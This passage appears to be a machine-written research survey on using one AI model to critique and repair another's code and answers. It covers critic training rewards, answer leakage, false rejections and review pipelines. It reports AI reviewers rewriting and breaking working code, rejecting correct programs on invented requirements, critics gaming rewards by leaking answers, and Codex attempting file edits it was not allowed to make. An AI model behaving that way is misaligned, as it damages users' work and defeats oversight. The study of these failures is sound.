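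Xiang and colleagues read several such cases and got the impression that Codex tends to rewrite a program while Claude repairs one detail, but they didn't count how often each happened. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) measured how much models rewrite in *When Models Edit Too Much*. They planted one or two small bugs in each of 400 Python functions, so they knew the smallest possible repair, and then asked models to fix them. To fix an off-by-one error that required changing only one line, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60.

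Zhu and colleagues measured unnecessary change by comparing the size of a model's edit with the size of the smallest repair, where a score of 0 means the two are equal. Among repairs that worked, GPT-5.5 averaged 0.30 and Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.07. When the researchers added a request to "keep as much of the original code as possible", GPT-5.5's score fell to 0.16, so the rewriting was partly a response to a vague instruction. The request also raised the average share of working repairs by 2.3 points across 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting.

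Many of the largest edits solved the task again instead of patching the draft. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 classify 530 working repairs with a score of at least 0.5, and it labelled 63.2% of them as new solutions. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) also found that models tend to regenerate a program when they should debug it. The precision of Gemini 2.5 Pro's edits fell by 40 points when it was not told to keep changes small.

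Asking a model for a repair can also make it more likely to judge that one is needed. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five models whether programs met their requirements, without letting them run tests. Some prompts asked only for a yes or no, while others also asked the model to explain and fix any program it rejected. All five models rejected more correct programs under the longer prompt. On one benchmark, the share of correct programs rejected rose from 26.2% to 73.2% for GPT-4o and from 26.2% to 36.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models usually accepted fewer faulty programs under the longer prompt too, so it mainly made them stricter.

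Tao and colleagues saw a related effect on the film ratings. Their standard prompt asked the model to agree or disagree with the earlier answer. When they instead told the model to revise only if it could identify a specific error, it revised much less often and did less damage, but revision still made the ratings worse overall.

The prompt can't fully explain Xiang and colleagues' results, because Claude received the same one and broke only eight correct drafts in total, compared with 19 for Codex. An open-ended prompt probably does the most harm with a model that already tends to find fault and rewrite. Newer GPT models still seem to be strict reviewers. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), GPT-5.6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6 Astra rejected 41% to 58% of correct programs, while four Claude models accepted most of the incorrect ones.

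Skill therefore explains most of the gain when Claude revises Codex's drafts. When Codex revises Claude's drafts, the results seem to get worse because Claude left little to repair and Codex rewrote programs that already worked. A developer can't change the first cause but can easily test the second by telling the reviewer to return the draft unchanged unless it can name a specific error.

### Advice instead of replacement

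A stricter way to prevent harmful rewrites is to stop the reviewer from editing at all, as GitHub does. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (Xu and Chen, 2026) tested a system in which a coding agent finishes its answer and an agent from another company comments on it. In a pilot with 20 questions about a real codebase, eight reviews contained a finding that would have substantially improved the answer.

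Codex made such a finding in six of ten reviews of Claude's answers, while Claude did so in two of ten reviews of Codex's. Xu and Chen warn against using these counts to rank the models, because the tasks differed between the two directions and a Claude model decided which findings mattered. They also didn't test whether acting on the findings improved anything. Still, the results suggest that Codex can notice important problems in Claude's work. Xiang and colleagues could easily have missed this in their experiment, because they counted only the programs that Codex wrote in response.

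## Can a critic be trained to improve another model's repairs?

A critic that comments without editing is useful only if the author can act on its comments. Several research groups have trained critics to write comments that the author can act on. In most of their experiments, the critic finds and explains the flaw and usually suggests a change, then the author makes the repair.

OpenAI's CriticGPT, an early example from 2024, wrote critiques of code for people to use, rather than for other models. McAleese and colleagues trained it on people's ratings of its critiques, and it found more bugs than the human reviewers they hired. It also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with CriticGPT reported fewer of these nonexistent bugs than the model did alone, but an automated fixer may try to fix every bug reported to it. People may also rate a critique highly because it reads well,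 whether or not it leads to a better repair.

### Rewarding the critic for the author's success

Newer methods reward the critic when its comments lead to a good revision. The author model writes a draft, the critic comments on it, and the author revises the draft using the comments. Training makes critiques that earn a reward more likely and leaves the author unchanged.

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, used this loop on competitive programming problems. Their method, CTRL, gives the critic a reward of 1 if the revised program passes every test and 0 if it doesn't. The critic writes several critiques of the same draft, and training compares their rewards:

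**Advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group**

If one critique in a group of four leads to a working program, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The successful critique then has an advantage of 1.73, and each of the others has −0.58. Training makes the successful critique more likely and the others less likely. If all four succeed or all four fail, the critic learns nothing from that draft.

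In the test below, Qwen2.5-Coder wrote and revised the programs, and the critic started as a copy of the same model. The last two columns give shares of all problems, so their difference is the net gain.

| Feedback | Problems solved | Repaired | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88% | – | – |
| Untrained critic | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% |
| Untrained critic that sees test results | 11.76% | 3.88% | 0.00% |
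| CTRL critic | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% |
| CTRL critic, three rounds | 15.15% | 8.12% | 0.85% |

Training the critic doubled the repairs and halved the breakages. After one round, the trained critic did as well without test results as the untrained critic did with them. A difference between model families can't explain the improvement, because the critic and author started as the same model.

### Rewarding a correct verdict

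Rewarding the critic for correctly judging whether the draft is right takes less compute, because the author doesn't have to revise it. In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) show why a correct verdict may not be enough. They first trained a copy of Qwen2.5-14B to imitate a stronger model's critiques. On AIME 2025 problems, this raised the accuracy of its verdicts from 51.8% to 80.6%, but the accuracy of the author's revised answers rose only from 14.5% to 15.0%. The critic often pointed to an error without explaining how to correct it, or reached the right verdict through faulty reasoning.

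Their solution was a double reward:

**Reward = verdict reward + λ × share of revisions that are correct**

The verdict reward is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. The second part of the reward counts only when the draft is wrong and the critic says so. The author then makes eight revisions. With λ = 1, a critique that leads to six correct revisions gets a total reward of 1.75, while a vaguer one that leads to two gets 1.25. Generating revisions takes a lot of compute, so the researchers used only the verdict reward for the first 600 training steps and both rewards for the next 300.

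The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-14B's final answers. The author revised an answer only if the critic rejected it.

| Critic | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 13.7% | 45.8% |
| Untrained copy of the author | 14.5% | 13.7% | 45.8% |
| Verdict reward throughout | 19.6% | 21.7% | 53.6% |
| Verdict reward, then both | 21.2% | 23.0% | 55.7% |

The double reward gave the best results, but more than three-quarters of the gain on each set came from the verdict reward. Better verdicts help in this pipeline even if the advice doesn't improve, because they protect correct answers and give the author a second attempt at wrong ones.

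In one experiment, the author was a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, and the critic was trained from the same model. Training the critic with the double reward raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 49.1% to 56.3%, compared with 50.0% for self-critique. The verdict reward alone reached 55.1%, and it did slightly better than the double reward on the other two test sets.

### Rewarding the revision alone

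The opposite shortcut is to reward only the author's revised answer. *Critique-RL* tested two versions of this with Qwen2.5-3B on school mathematics problems, and neither taught the critic to judge both correct and wrong drafts well. When the critic earned a reward for every correct final answer, it became too cautious, preserving correct drafts but doing little to repair wrong ones. The second version gave a reward of 1 for repairing a wrong draft and only 0.2 for keeping a correct one. This critic repaired more drafts but also led the author to change more correct answers to wrong ones.

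Critique-RL therefore trains the critic in two stages. The first stage rewards only correct verdicts. The second adds a reward for a correct revision, keeps a smaller reward for the verdict, and penalises the critic for moving too far from the first-stage model. Both stages helped: with Qwen2.5-3B on MATH, a set of competition problems, the full method reached 48.6%, compared with 47.6% without the first stage and 45.9% without the second.

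The main experiments again used the same base model for the author and critic. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Critic | MATH | GSM8K (school mathematics) | AQuA (multiple-choice algebra) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | 75.7% | 63.4% |
| Trained by imitation | 51.8% | 78.8% | 59.5% |
| CTRL | 53.9% | 81.4% | 65.0% |
| Critique-RL | 58.4% | 87.7% | 65.8% |

The average gain over no critic was 9.0 points. The researchers also compared the smaller 3B model with a version of Self-Refine trained on the same data. On GSM8K, Self-Refine reached 71.4% after one round and 72.7% after two, while Critique-RL reached 75.9%.

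To check whether the gain came from the two extra model calls, the researchers trained the 7B author model directly to solve MATH problems and took a majority vote over 12 of its answers. The vote was 56.8% accurate, compared with 58.4% for a single round with the trained critic.

### Judging revisions without an answer key

These rewards require a test or an answer key, which a dialogue or a summary doesn't have. The method that Yu and colleagues developed, called RCO, uses a judge model instead. For each critique, the author writes five revisions, and the judge compares each one with the draft in both possible orders. The critic's reward is the *critique utility*:

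**Critique utility = (comparisons the revision wins + ½ × ties) / all comparisons**

If the revisions win six of the ten comparisons, tie two and lose two, the utility is 0.7. A value of 0.5 means the revisions are no better than the draft on average. Training raises the probability of the more useful critiques. At the researchers' setting, if one critique's utility is 0.1 higher than another's, training should multiply its probability relative to the other's by about 2.7.

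Yu and colleagues trained critics on dialogue, summaries, questions, mathematics and code. They tested the critics with five Llama models as authors, using GPT-4 to measure utility. The table shows averages over the five models, with utility multiplied by 100.

| Feedback | Utility | GSM8K | MATH | MBPP (short programs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | – | 42.1% | 17.1% | 35.8% |
| Revision without a critique | 72.6 | 54.4% | 22.9% | 37.2% |
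| Untrained Llama 3 8B critic | 75.8 | 58.1% | 25.4% | 39.3% |
| RCO-trained Llama 3 8B critic | 84.3 | 71.0% | 32.3% | 41.1% |
| Untrained Llama 3 70B critic | 82.2 | 76.1% | 36.9% | 41.6% |

The trained 8B critic had a higher utility than the untrained 70B critic, but the 70B critic still led to more correct answers in mathematics, so training for the role made up for only part of the difference in ability.

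The researchers also trained a critic to write critiques that a judge model preferred, regardless of the revisions they led to. Its utility fell to 72.9 after training. Human raters preferred RCO's critiques to this critic's by 38.0% to 29.5%, with the rest tied, and preferred the revisions based on RCO's critiques by a wider margin, 47.5% to 27.0%. So the critiques that look best aren't always the ones that help the author most.

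The judge used in training didn't need to be a different model. Utility still reached 82.6 when the 8B critic's own base model judged the revisions, but only 77.5 with a judge that was barely better than chance on a standard test.

### Authors the critic has not trained with

A specialised critic would be more useful if it also worked with new authors without retraining. Yu and colleagues tested this with Llama 3 70B, which had not served as an author during training. Its utility was 87.5 when it revised its drafts without a critique. Before RCO training, critiques from five much smaller models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, all lowered utility, to between 71.4 and 82.9. After the training, critiques from all five raised it above that baseline, to between 89.1 and 93.6.

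The gains in Critique-RL were smaller when the model writing the answers was much stronger than the critic. A trained 7B critic raised Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy from 79.1% to 80.3% on MATH-500, or about six more correct answers, and from 21.4% to 23.5% on TheoremQA, a set of university-level questions. A critic trained only by imitation added 0.3 points or less on either set.

In the same study, with a DeepSeek reasoning model as author, the Critique-RL critic raised accuracy on TheoremQA from 21.6% to 30.4%. The critic trained by imitation raised it almost as much, to 29.8%, even though only 24% of its verdicts were correct. Most of the gain therefore probably came from giving the author a second attempt.

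In programming, Xie and colleagues report that their Qwen critic also helped the stronger GPT-4o, raising its success rate by up to 23.5% in relative terms. Tang, Xiang and colleagues also tested their critic with larger models, but used it only to discard answers before a majority vote. With 32 answers from the reasoning model QwQ, this raised accuracy by 1.5 points over an ordinary vote. This shows that the critic could judge a stronger model's work, but the test did not measure whether its advice would improve that model's repairs.

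### When the critic supplies the answer

A critic that is rewarded for the author's success can take a shortcut by solving the problem and putting the solution in the critique. For the function that adds the numbers from 1 to n, it could write "return n(n + 1)/2" without noticing the off-by-one error in the loop. The author copies the formula, the program passes its tests, and the critic gets the full reward.

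In *answer leakage*, the critic solves the problem again and supplies the answer in its critique, so finding the flaw and fixing it are no longer separate roles. The critic may also have learned little about explaining errors, which would make it less useful on problems it can't solve.

Leakage is hard to define because good advice often contains part of the fix. Telling the author to change a loop's limit to n + 1 states the whole fix, but it is also an ordinary code review comment. The clearest cases of leakage are critiques that would be just as useful to a model that had never seen the draft.

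Tang, Xiang and colleagues took the most precautions against the critic giving away the answer. Their prompt tells the critic not to solve the problem and adds, "Do not expose any answer!" They also filtered the examples for imitation training to remove critiques that risked revealing the solution. The model that revises the solution sees the critic's final feedback but not the long reasoning before it. However, later training rewards the critic for correct revisions without penalizing leaks, so it could undo some of this work. The researchers did not measure how often the trained critic gave answers away.

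The other methods have weaker protection against critics giving away the answer. *Critique-RL* describes no safeguard. Most of the prompts in RCO ask for suggestions without forbidding the answer, though the prompt for one critic, UltraCM-13B, tells it never to provide the reference answer. Training still raised that critic's utility from 63.6 to 78.8. If the critic followed that instruction, this suggests that critics can improve without giving away answers. In *No More Stale Feedback* (2026), which trains critics for AI agents, the prompt allows only one or two high-level suggestions. The limit is meant to keep training stable, but it also leaves less room for a full solution.

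One simple test is to have the critic solve the same problems alone. If the author's revisions are no better than the critic's answers, the critic may just be passing on its solutions. Experimenters could also delete final answers and finished code from the critiques and measure how much of the gain remains.

In Critique-RL, training the 7B author directly to solve MATH problems gave 49.8% accuracy with a single answer, well below the 58.4% it reached with a trained critic. This is some indirect evidence that the critic wasn't just a better problem-solver passing on its answers, since the two figures should have been closer if it were. But the critic had different training, so the gap doesn't rule that out.

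### Letting the critic make the repair

Leakage isn't a problem if the critic is supposed to write the remedy. *CriticGen* (Du, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) combines the critic and fixer in one model, which works on answers from a range of authors. A separate model first writes a rubric for each answer, with about eight criteria, each scored from 0 to 5. For each criterion in turn, the critic scores the answer, explains the score, suggests a change and rewrites the answer. It learned this by imitating about 1.2 million examples from GPT-5, without any reward for successful revisions.

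The combined model, based on Qwen2.5-7B, improved 73.2% of answers and made 6.7% worse. Before training, the same model improved 69.5% and made 10.8% worse. Some larger models without this training did about as well. Ministral 3 14B improved 73.8% of answers, and Qwen2.5-32B made only 4.3% worse. GPT-5 both wrote the training examples and judged the rewrites, so the scores may partly reflect how closely the model imitates GPT-5. Each score also covers a single criterion, so an answer that improves in clarity can still be wrong.

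The stronger argument for this design comes from a test of its steps. Du and colleagues trained versions of a 4B model with some of the steps missing:

| Steps before the rewrite | Answers improved |
|---|---|
| Score, explanation and suggestion | 73.5% |
| Score and suggestion | 60.5% |
| Score and explanation | 61.6% |
| None | 62.4% |

The model did much better when it wrote both a diagnosis and a prescription before the repair, so dividing the work into steps can help even when one model does all of them. With only one of the two, it did no better than when it rewrote the answer immediately. Bai and colleagues had found that large models revised about as well without a critique, so the benefit may depend on the model's size or training. Du and colleagues did not test whether the models that wrote the original answers could use the same suggestions, so they did not compare using one model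 to critique and repair with using a separate critic.

### A different model or a trained one?

*Cross-Refine* (Wang, Anikina and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of using different models without training them. One model explained its answer to a question, a critic gave feedback and suggested an explanation, and the first model then revised its own explanation. The researchers tried every pairing of Qwen2-7B, Mixtral-8x7B and Llama 3 70B, including each model with itself, and compared the results with Self-Refine.

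Cross-Refine usually beat Self-Refine on commonsense questions and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. On health questions, it beat Self-Refine on all three automatic measures when the same model filled both roles, but most pairings of different models did worse. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models lacked the medical knowledge to give each other good feedback. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from the procedure rather than from using a second model.

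The procedure also involves answer leakage, because the critic writes its own version of the explanation. In 22 of 27 combinations of models and task, the revised explanation was closer in meaning to the critic's version than to the first draft. Wang and colleagues conclude that the critic's suggested version matters as much as its feedback, but their evidence is mixed. When they left the suggested version out in one test, one automatic score got worse and the other two improved.

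The experiments with trained critics suggest more clearly that the gains come from training. In the main tests of CTRL, RefCritic and Critique-RL, the critic and author came from the same base model, so the gains did not depend on using a different model family. In the tests that used an untrained copy of the author as critic, scores rose by only about half a point for Qwen2.5-Coder and 0.1 points or less for Qwen2.5-14B.

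Training a separate critic may improve results only slightly more than training a model to revise its own answers. In *Critique-RL*, the same 7B base model scored 56.5% on MATH when trained to revise with SCoRe, compared with 58.4% for the author model with a trained critic. The main practical advantage of a separate critic is that a developer can pair it with other author models, including closed ones that outsiders can't train.

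Training can also help the model that receives the feedback, which often fails to use good advice. *ReCrit* (2026) trains a model to make more useful corrections and fewer harmful changes in response to a critic. This raised Qwen3.5-4B's average accuracy after feedback from 38.2% to 51.5% on three benchmarks, while the best alternative training method reached 41.7%.

None of these studies compared two critics of similar ability that had received the same training, one from the author model's family and one from another, so they don't show whether using a different family would still help after both were trained. A developer who can train a critic and has tests to score the revisions could reasonably start by training a copy of the author model.

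## What must a critic be able to see, and how should its finding be passed on?

Training can make a critic's comments more useful, but no critic can report a flaw if its input contains no evidence of it, such as the violations of unseen architecture rules in Wynter's experiment. A developer can therefore change what the critic sees as well as which model reviews the work.

### Ten models review finished code

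*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* describes BOBA-Bench, a benchmark based on the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. It has 280 chains of 20 coding requests each. An agent handles each request in a new conversation, starting from the code it left after the previous request. Hidden tests grade each result, but the agent never learns the outcome, so it may build on its own mistakes.

The researchers used code from these runs to test ten models as reviewers. They collected 109 wrong implementations by each model and paired each one with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. Every reviewer judged all 2,180 programs without knowing which model had written them. Reviewers could write and run tests before accepting or rejecting a program, but they did not repair any code, so the experiment covers only detection.

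The researchers summarise each reviewer's accuracy with Youden's J:

**J = share of wrong code rejected + share of correct code accepted − 1**

J corresponds to d − e in the formula for net gain, where d is the share of flawed drafts that the critic flags and e is its false-alarm rate. A perfect reviewer scores 1, and one that accepts everything, rejects everything or tosses a coin scores 0.

| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected | J | Pairs judged correctly |
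|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 0.15 | 18.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.9% | 2.8% | 0.08 | 9.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.9% | 1.2% | 0.05 | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% | 0.03 | 4.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% | 0.04 | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 0.04 | 12.9% |
| GPT-6.1 | 41.6% | 57.1% | 0.01 | 8.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 0.01 | 8.6% |

Two GLM models were also lenient and scored 0.01 and −0.02. The GPT models caught far more wrong code than the others, but mainly because they rejected more code overall. GPT-6 Astra gave both programs the same verdict in about five of six pairs, which suggests that its verdicts depended mostly on something the two programs shared.

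These cases were hard because the models had already submitted the incorrect programs as finished, usually after running their own tests, so few obvious mistakes remained. For nine of the ten models, the most common mistake was breaking something they had not been asked to change.

In one chain, for example, GPT-5.6 had added two decorators, which are labels placed above a Python function to change what it does. The next request was for a way to stack them. GPT-5.6 looked at the project's history, decided there was no earlier behaviour to preserve, and rewrote the decorators in a way that stopped them working on their own. The new code passed the tests GPT-5.6 could see but failed two hidden tests from the earlier request. A reviewer that saw only the latest request would have no description of what the decorators were originally supposed to do. The missing description doesn't fully explain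 the failure, though, because five of the ten models handled the same request correctly on their first attempt.

### Reviewing one's own code

The GPT reviewers accepted their own code much more often than other models' code, even in a new session with the author's identity hidden. Each accepted 68–82% of its own wrong programs, compared with 37–52% of other models'. Each rejected 14–34% of its own correct programs, compared with 45–61% of other models'.

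When a GPT model reviews another model's code instead of its own, it catches 30 to 36 more of every 100 wrong programs but also rejects 27 to 31 more of every 100 correct ones. Most of the difference comes from stricter reviewing rather than a better ability to tell correct programs from wrong ones.

Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own wrong programs and 75% of those written by other models. This is better evidence for using a different model, because Opus 5.5 rejected little correct code overall. But it was also the strongest author, so its mistakes may have been harder to spot. Four of the other six lenient reviewers showed no clear difference between their own code and other models'.

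### Why reviewers reject correct code

Some false alarms come from requirements the reviewer invented. Jin and Chen, whose models became stricter when asked to explain and fix their objections, also classified the reasons for 4,190 false rejections. In 48% of cases, the stated reason was faulty logic in the program, often without an input on which it would fail. Another 14% of the rejections were based on a requirement that wasn't in the task, 13% on a boundary error that didn't exist, and 12% on a misreading of the task. Complaints about style or speed were rare, so telling a reviewer to ignore style would remove few of these false alarms.

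Jin and Chen's remedy is to run the code. When a reviewer rejects a program and proposes a fix, their filter runs the original and the fix on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests written by GPT-4o. If the original passes and the fix fails or behaves identically, the filter overturns the rejection. If only the fix passes, the rejection stands.

On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the filter reduced the average share of correct programs that were rejected from 54.8% to 16.3%. On two other benchmarks, that share fell from 69.0% to 28.9% and from 51.0% to 24.0%. The share of wrong programs that were accepted rose by no more than 2.5 percentage points for any model.

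These results depend on having good tests. The filter used the benchmark's own tests, and a developer who already has tests of that quality could run them on the draft without a reviewer. Where the tests were less thorough, the filter let faulty programs through slightly more often.

### Tests from someone who hasn't seen the code

Letting a reviewer write its own tests is not enough. In BOBA-Bench, the reviewers' tests ran and exercised the code in 94–98% of reviews, and counting only those reviews changed no rate by more than two points. A test needs an expected result as well as an input, and a reviewer that has misunderstood what the program should do will get the expected result wrong.

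Seeing the code can cause this kind of misunderstanding. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) studied the common workflow in which a model writes a program and then its tests. They had five models generate programs, kept faulty ones whose errors were not too obvious, and compared tests written with and without access to the faulty code. Tests written after the faulty code caught about 14% of the faults, while tests written from the task description alone caught 25%. Asking the models to reason step by step did not remove the problem.

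Hiding the code therefore helped even with the same model, although the tests still missed three-quarters of the faults. Sion and April (2026) compared a change of context with a change of model in *Who Verifies the Builder?*. They planted 46 faults in three services whose behaviour depends on earlier requests. A verifier wrote tests from the specification and the public interface, without seeing the code or the conversation that produced it. Later it could read the code and add tests, but could not change the earlier ones.

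The verifier in a new context detected more of the faults than the author's own tests did (p = 0.006 after correction for multiple comparisons). Using a model from another provider as the verifier did not increase detection further. This is the most direct evidence here that reading the specification in a new context can matter more than using a different model.

However, the programs were correct before Sion and April added the faults. The author understood the specification but had not tested every interaction. A different model might be more useful when the author has misread the specification, because another copy of the author could make the same mistake.

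Tests written from a specification can also reject correct code. Sion and April found few such errors, but the errors were common in BOBA-Bench, where four models wrote test suites from the specification alone. Only 30–56% of the suites accepted the developers' correct implementation. The suites rejected 13–84% of wrong implementations, depending on the model, but those figures come from only 7 to 20 projects per model. A developer should check a new test suite against the specification, or against code known to work, before treating a failed test as proof of a flaw.

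Hiding information from a critic doesn't always help. In Song's experiment with planted errors, withholding the original request raised F1 by 2.2 and 3.0 points for the two Gemini reviewers and lowered it by 0.2 points for GPT-5.4. Song did not test these differences for significance, and the pattern depends on how the analysis treats failed calls. Some of the planted errors, such as contradictions within a document, were visible without the request. But a critic needs the request to detect that a requested feature is missing.

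### What one message from outside adds

BOBA-Bench also measured the value of reliable evidence without a second model. Whenever an agent submitted wrong code, the researchers told it that external verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair the code. They didn't tell it which test had failed or why, so it had to diagnose the problem itself.

The five models tested this way repaired 29–45% of their mistakes in one round when they received the message in the conversation where they had written the code. Restarting from the same faulty code in a new conversation without the message did not help, so the improvement came from being told that something was wrong.

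A successful repair also made the next request less likely to fail. The failure rate was 3–12% after a repair, compared with 23–31% when the mistake remained. Part of that difference may arise because mistakes that are difficult to repair tend to occur in harder parts of the work.

The researchers then ran the benchmark's normal procedure, sending the message after failed requests and starting a new conversation for each repair. Across ten models, the average share of chains that ended with every hidden test passing rose from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 percentage point for GPT-5.6 to 22 for GLM-5.3 and was statistically significant for seven of the ten.

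The extra repairs also raised the share of chains in which a working test broke at some point by 3 to 9 percentage points, depending on the model. The repair rounds added 47 to 294 model calls per chain.

Naming the failing tests made one round far more productive. The table shows the share of mistakes that each model repaired when it continued the original conversation:

| Message | GPT-5.6 | Kimi K3 |
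|---|---|---|
| "Verification failed", one round | 30.0% | 29.5% |
| Names of the failing tests, one round | 46.4% | 46.8% |
| "Verification failed", up to three rounds | 44.3% | 48.2% |
| "Verification failed", up to eight rounds | 53.9% | 58.7% |

Naming the tests a single time worked about as well as three rejections without details. After the fourth such rejection, each further round added at most about two points, and over 40% of the mistakes remained after all eight rounds.

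The test names mattered even more when the repair took place in a new conversation. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 44.5% of its mistakes in one round with the names, but only 28.8% after four bare rejections. For GPT-6.1, the figures were 37.1% and 14.4%. But the models also edited more when they had more information, and so did more damage. A round with test names broke a previously passing test about 12% of the time for both models, compared with 7% for Opus 5.5 and 5% for GPT-6.1 after a bare rejection.

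These gains are close to an upper limit, because the hidden tests that triggered the messages also graded the repairs. An ordinary test suite and a user trying out the program would each miss some mistakes.

### The cost of false alarms

A real checker will also reject some correct work. To measure how much harm this does, the researchers ran 100 chains with each of two models and sent the same message after randomly chosen correct submissions. Each chain was one continuous conversation and counted as complete only if every request passed after at most one repair.

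| Correct submissions rejected | Chains completed by GPT-5.6 | Chains completed by GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| No outside messages | 44% | 49% |
| None | 60% | 64% |
| 10% | 58% | 64% |
| 30% | 46% | 61% |
| 50% | 47% | 53% |

After a single false alarm, the agents almost always changed something, but the code still worked about 98% of the time. The effects accumulated over 20 requests. When the checker rejected half of the correct submissions, most of the gain disappeared and about a third of all model calls went into repairing code that already worked.

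The experiment used a simulated checker rather than model reviewers, but its results suggest how model reviewers would do. GPT-6 Astra rejects 58% of correct code, above the highest false-alarm rate in the table. It also accepts 40% of wrong code, whereas the simulated checker always reported a failed hidden test. Claude Opus 5.5 would raise few false alarms but report less than a quarter of the mistakes. Either model would probably recover only a small part of what the hidden tests recovered.

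Each false alarm does little harm, but that may also depend on what the critic tells the model that wrote the program. If the critic only rejects the program, the writer has nothing specific to change, so it can recheck its work and make a harmless edit. But a critic that rewrites the program puts its mistake directly into the code, as Codex did when it broke 12% of Claude's correct programs.

### What to include in the finding

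The evidence from BOBA-Bench supports passing on a specific observation instead of only a verdict. Sion and April recommend a reproducible counterexample, with the input or sequence of actions, what the program did, and the requirement it violated. In their example, a payment request times out, the customer's software retries it, and the system records two transactions instead of one. The program's author can run it to confirm the problem before changing anything.

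Sion and April would not give the author model the test code or a suggested fix. If the author model sees the tests, it may write code that passes them without meeting the specification. If the verifier designs the repair, it becomes a second author with an interest in its own solution. Sion and April did not compare this rule with other ways of reporting a flaw.

Counterexamples also avoid a weakness in models' explanations. When the models in Jin and Chen's study rightly rejected a program, their explanations described the recorded symptom at least 91% of the time but identified the right type of bug only 38–75% of the time. In one example, a function for counting digits stopped at 12 instead of 0. The reviewer noticed the wrong output but blamed a missing step, although the only fault was the stopping value. The gap may be somewhat exaggerated, because a broad symptom such as "incorrect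 output" is easier to match than a type of bug.

An explanation of a flaw can help the fixer a great deal, as Olausson and colleagues found when human programmers explained GPT-4's errors, but a wrong one can make the fixer look in the wrong place. A critic could therefore put the counterexample first and present its diagnosis and suggested change as a hypothesis. If it can't produce a counterexample, it should at least quote the requirement that the work violates. Having to quote the requirement would also expose many of the invented requirements behind the false rejections that Jin and Chen reported.

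It may also matter whether a finding goes to the conversation in which the author did the work or to a new one. A new conversation can help a critic judge a draft, but a fixer that starts in one loses the author's knowledge of the work. When the checker rejected one correct submission in ten, GPT-5.6 broke working code after 2% of these false alarms in the original conversation and 7% in a new one. GPT-6 Astra broke code after about 4% in both cases. When the checker rejected half of correct submissions, Astra's rates were 1.6% in the original conversation and 4.0% in a new one. These comparisons are small, but they give some reason to return findings to the original conversation.

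### Making sure that a review took place

If a critic reports no problems, it may have found none, or it may have received only part of the work. Xu and Chen designed a system that tries to tell these cases apart. It counts a review as complete only if the critic draws on another provider's allowance, receives the entire input, finishes in time and returns a usable answer. The critic must also be unable to change files, and the system must keep a record of each attempt.

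Xu and Chen tested the system with simulated reviewers that failed in different ways. In one test, the reviewer received 1%, 50%, 99% or all but one character of a 300,000-character input, then returned what looked like a normal verdict. An earlier version of the software accepted all four as completed reviews, but the repaired version rejected them.

The tests also showed that the software could count a review as complete if it was cancelled while the reviewer's process was shutting down. After they had begun collecting data for a later study, Xu and Chen found that the software also accepted any well-formed verdict, even if the reviewer's process had ended with an error. The software had not saved the exit codes, so they could not tell which reviews had this problem. They excluded all 27 records from the analysis and started again.

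Xu and Chen also asked real reviewers to edit files in ten temporary repositories, to check whether they could. Claude had no tools for writing files. Codex tried to write in all five of its trials, and every attempt failed. Removing the reviewers' ability to edit protected the files better than an instruction not to edit would have.

Their pilot with real coding agents needed 23 attempts to produce 20 reviews. Eight of the 20 reviews (40%, 95% confidence interval 19% to 64%) contained an important finding. The other 12 used the second provider's allowance without finding anything important. The median review took 118 seconds with Claude and 25 seconds with Codex, though the two reviewed different tasks.

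Failed reviews can distort research too. Song's original analysis scored 14 failed calls as reviews that found nothing, including nine whose output the software couldn't read. Eight of the 14 involved Gemini 2.5 Flash reviewing without the original request, so the scoring made that condition look worse than it was. Song later excluded all 14.

### Products that use another vendor's model

GitHub and Microsoft both offer products in which models from different companies check each other's work, but they give the reviewer different powers. GitHub's critic only advises. GitHub's documentation describes three levels of finding: blocking problems, which the author must fix for the work to succeed; non-blocking problems; and lower-priority suggestions. The critic is configured not to comment on things like formatting and naming.

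Copilot can request a critique before it has written any code, because a plan is easier to change than a finished program. It can also request one during complex work, after writing tests, or when it gets stuck. It usually skips the critique for small changes.

In GitHub's own tests, Claude Sonnet with a GPT-5.4 critic scored 3.8% higher than Sonnet alone on problems that involved at least three files and would normally take 70 or more steps. In one example from GitHub's announcement, three files read a stored value that the new code had stopped writing. A critic that saw only the edited lines could not have found this conflict, so the benefit depended on access to the rest of the code as well as the choice of model.

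Researcher is an agent in Microsoft 365 Copilot that writes research reports. With its Critique option, GPT writes a report and Claude makes a second pass to improve the report's structure and completeness. The process also checks that key statements have clear citations. Claude therefore seems to act as both critic and fixer. The option is in early access, and Microsoft warns that its features may change.

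*Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher*, a Microsoft blog post by gauravanand (2026), reports results on DRACO, a set of 100 research tasks in ten fields. Researcher with Critique scored 7.0 points higher than Perplexity Deep Research running Claude Opus 4.6, the best system in the original DRACO paper. The comparison is with another company's product, so it doesn't show how much of the difference came from Claude's review.
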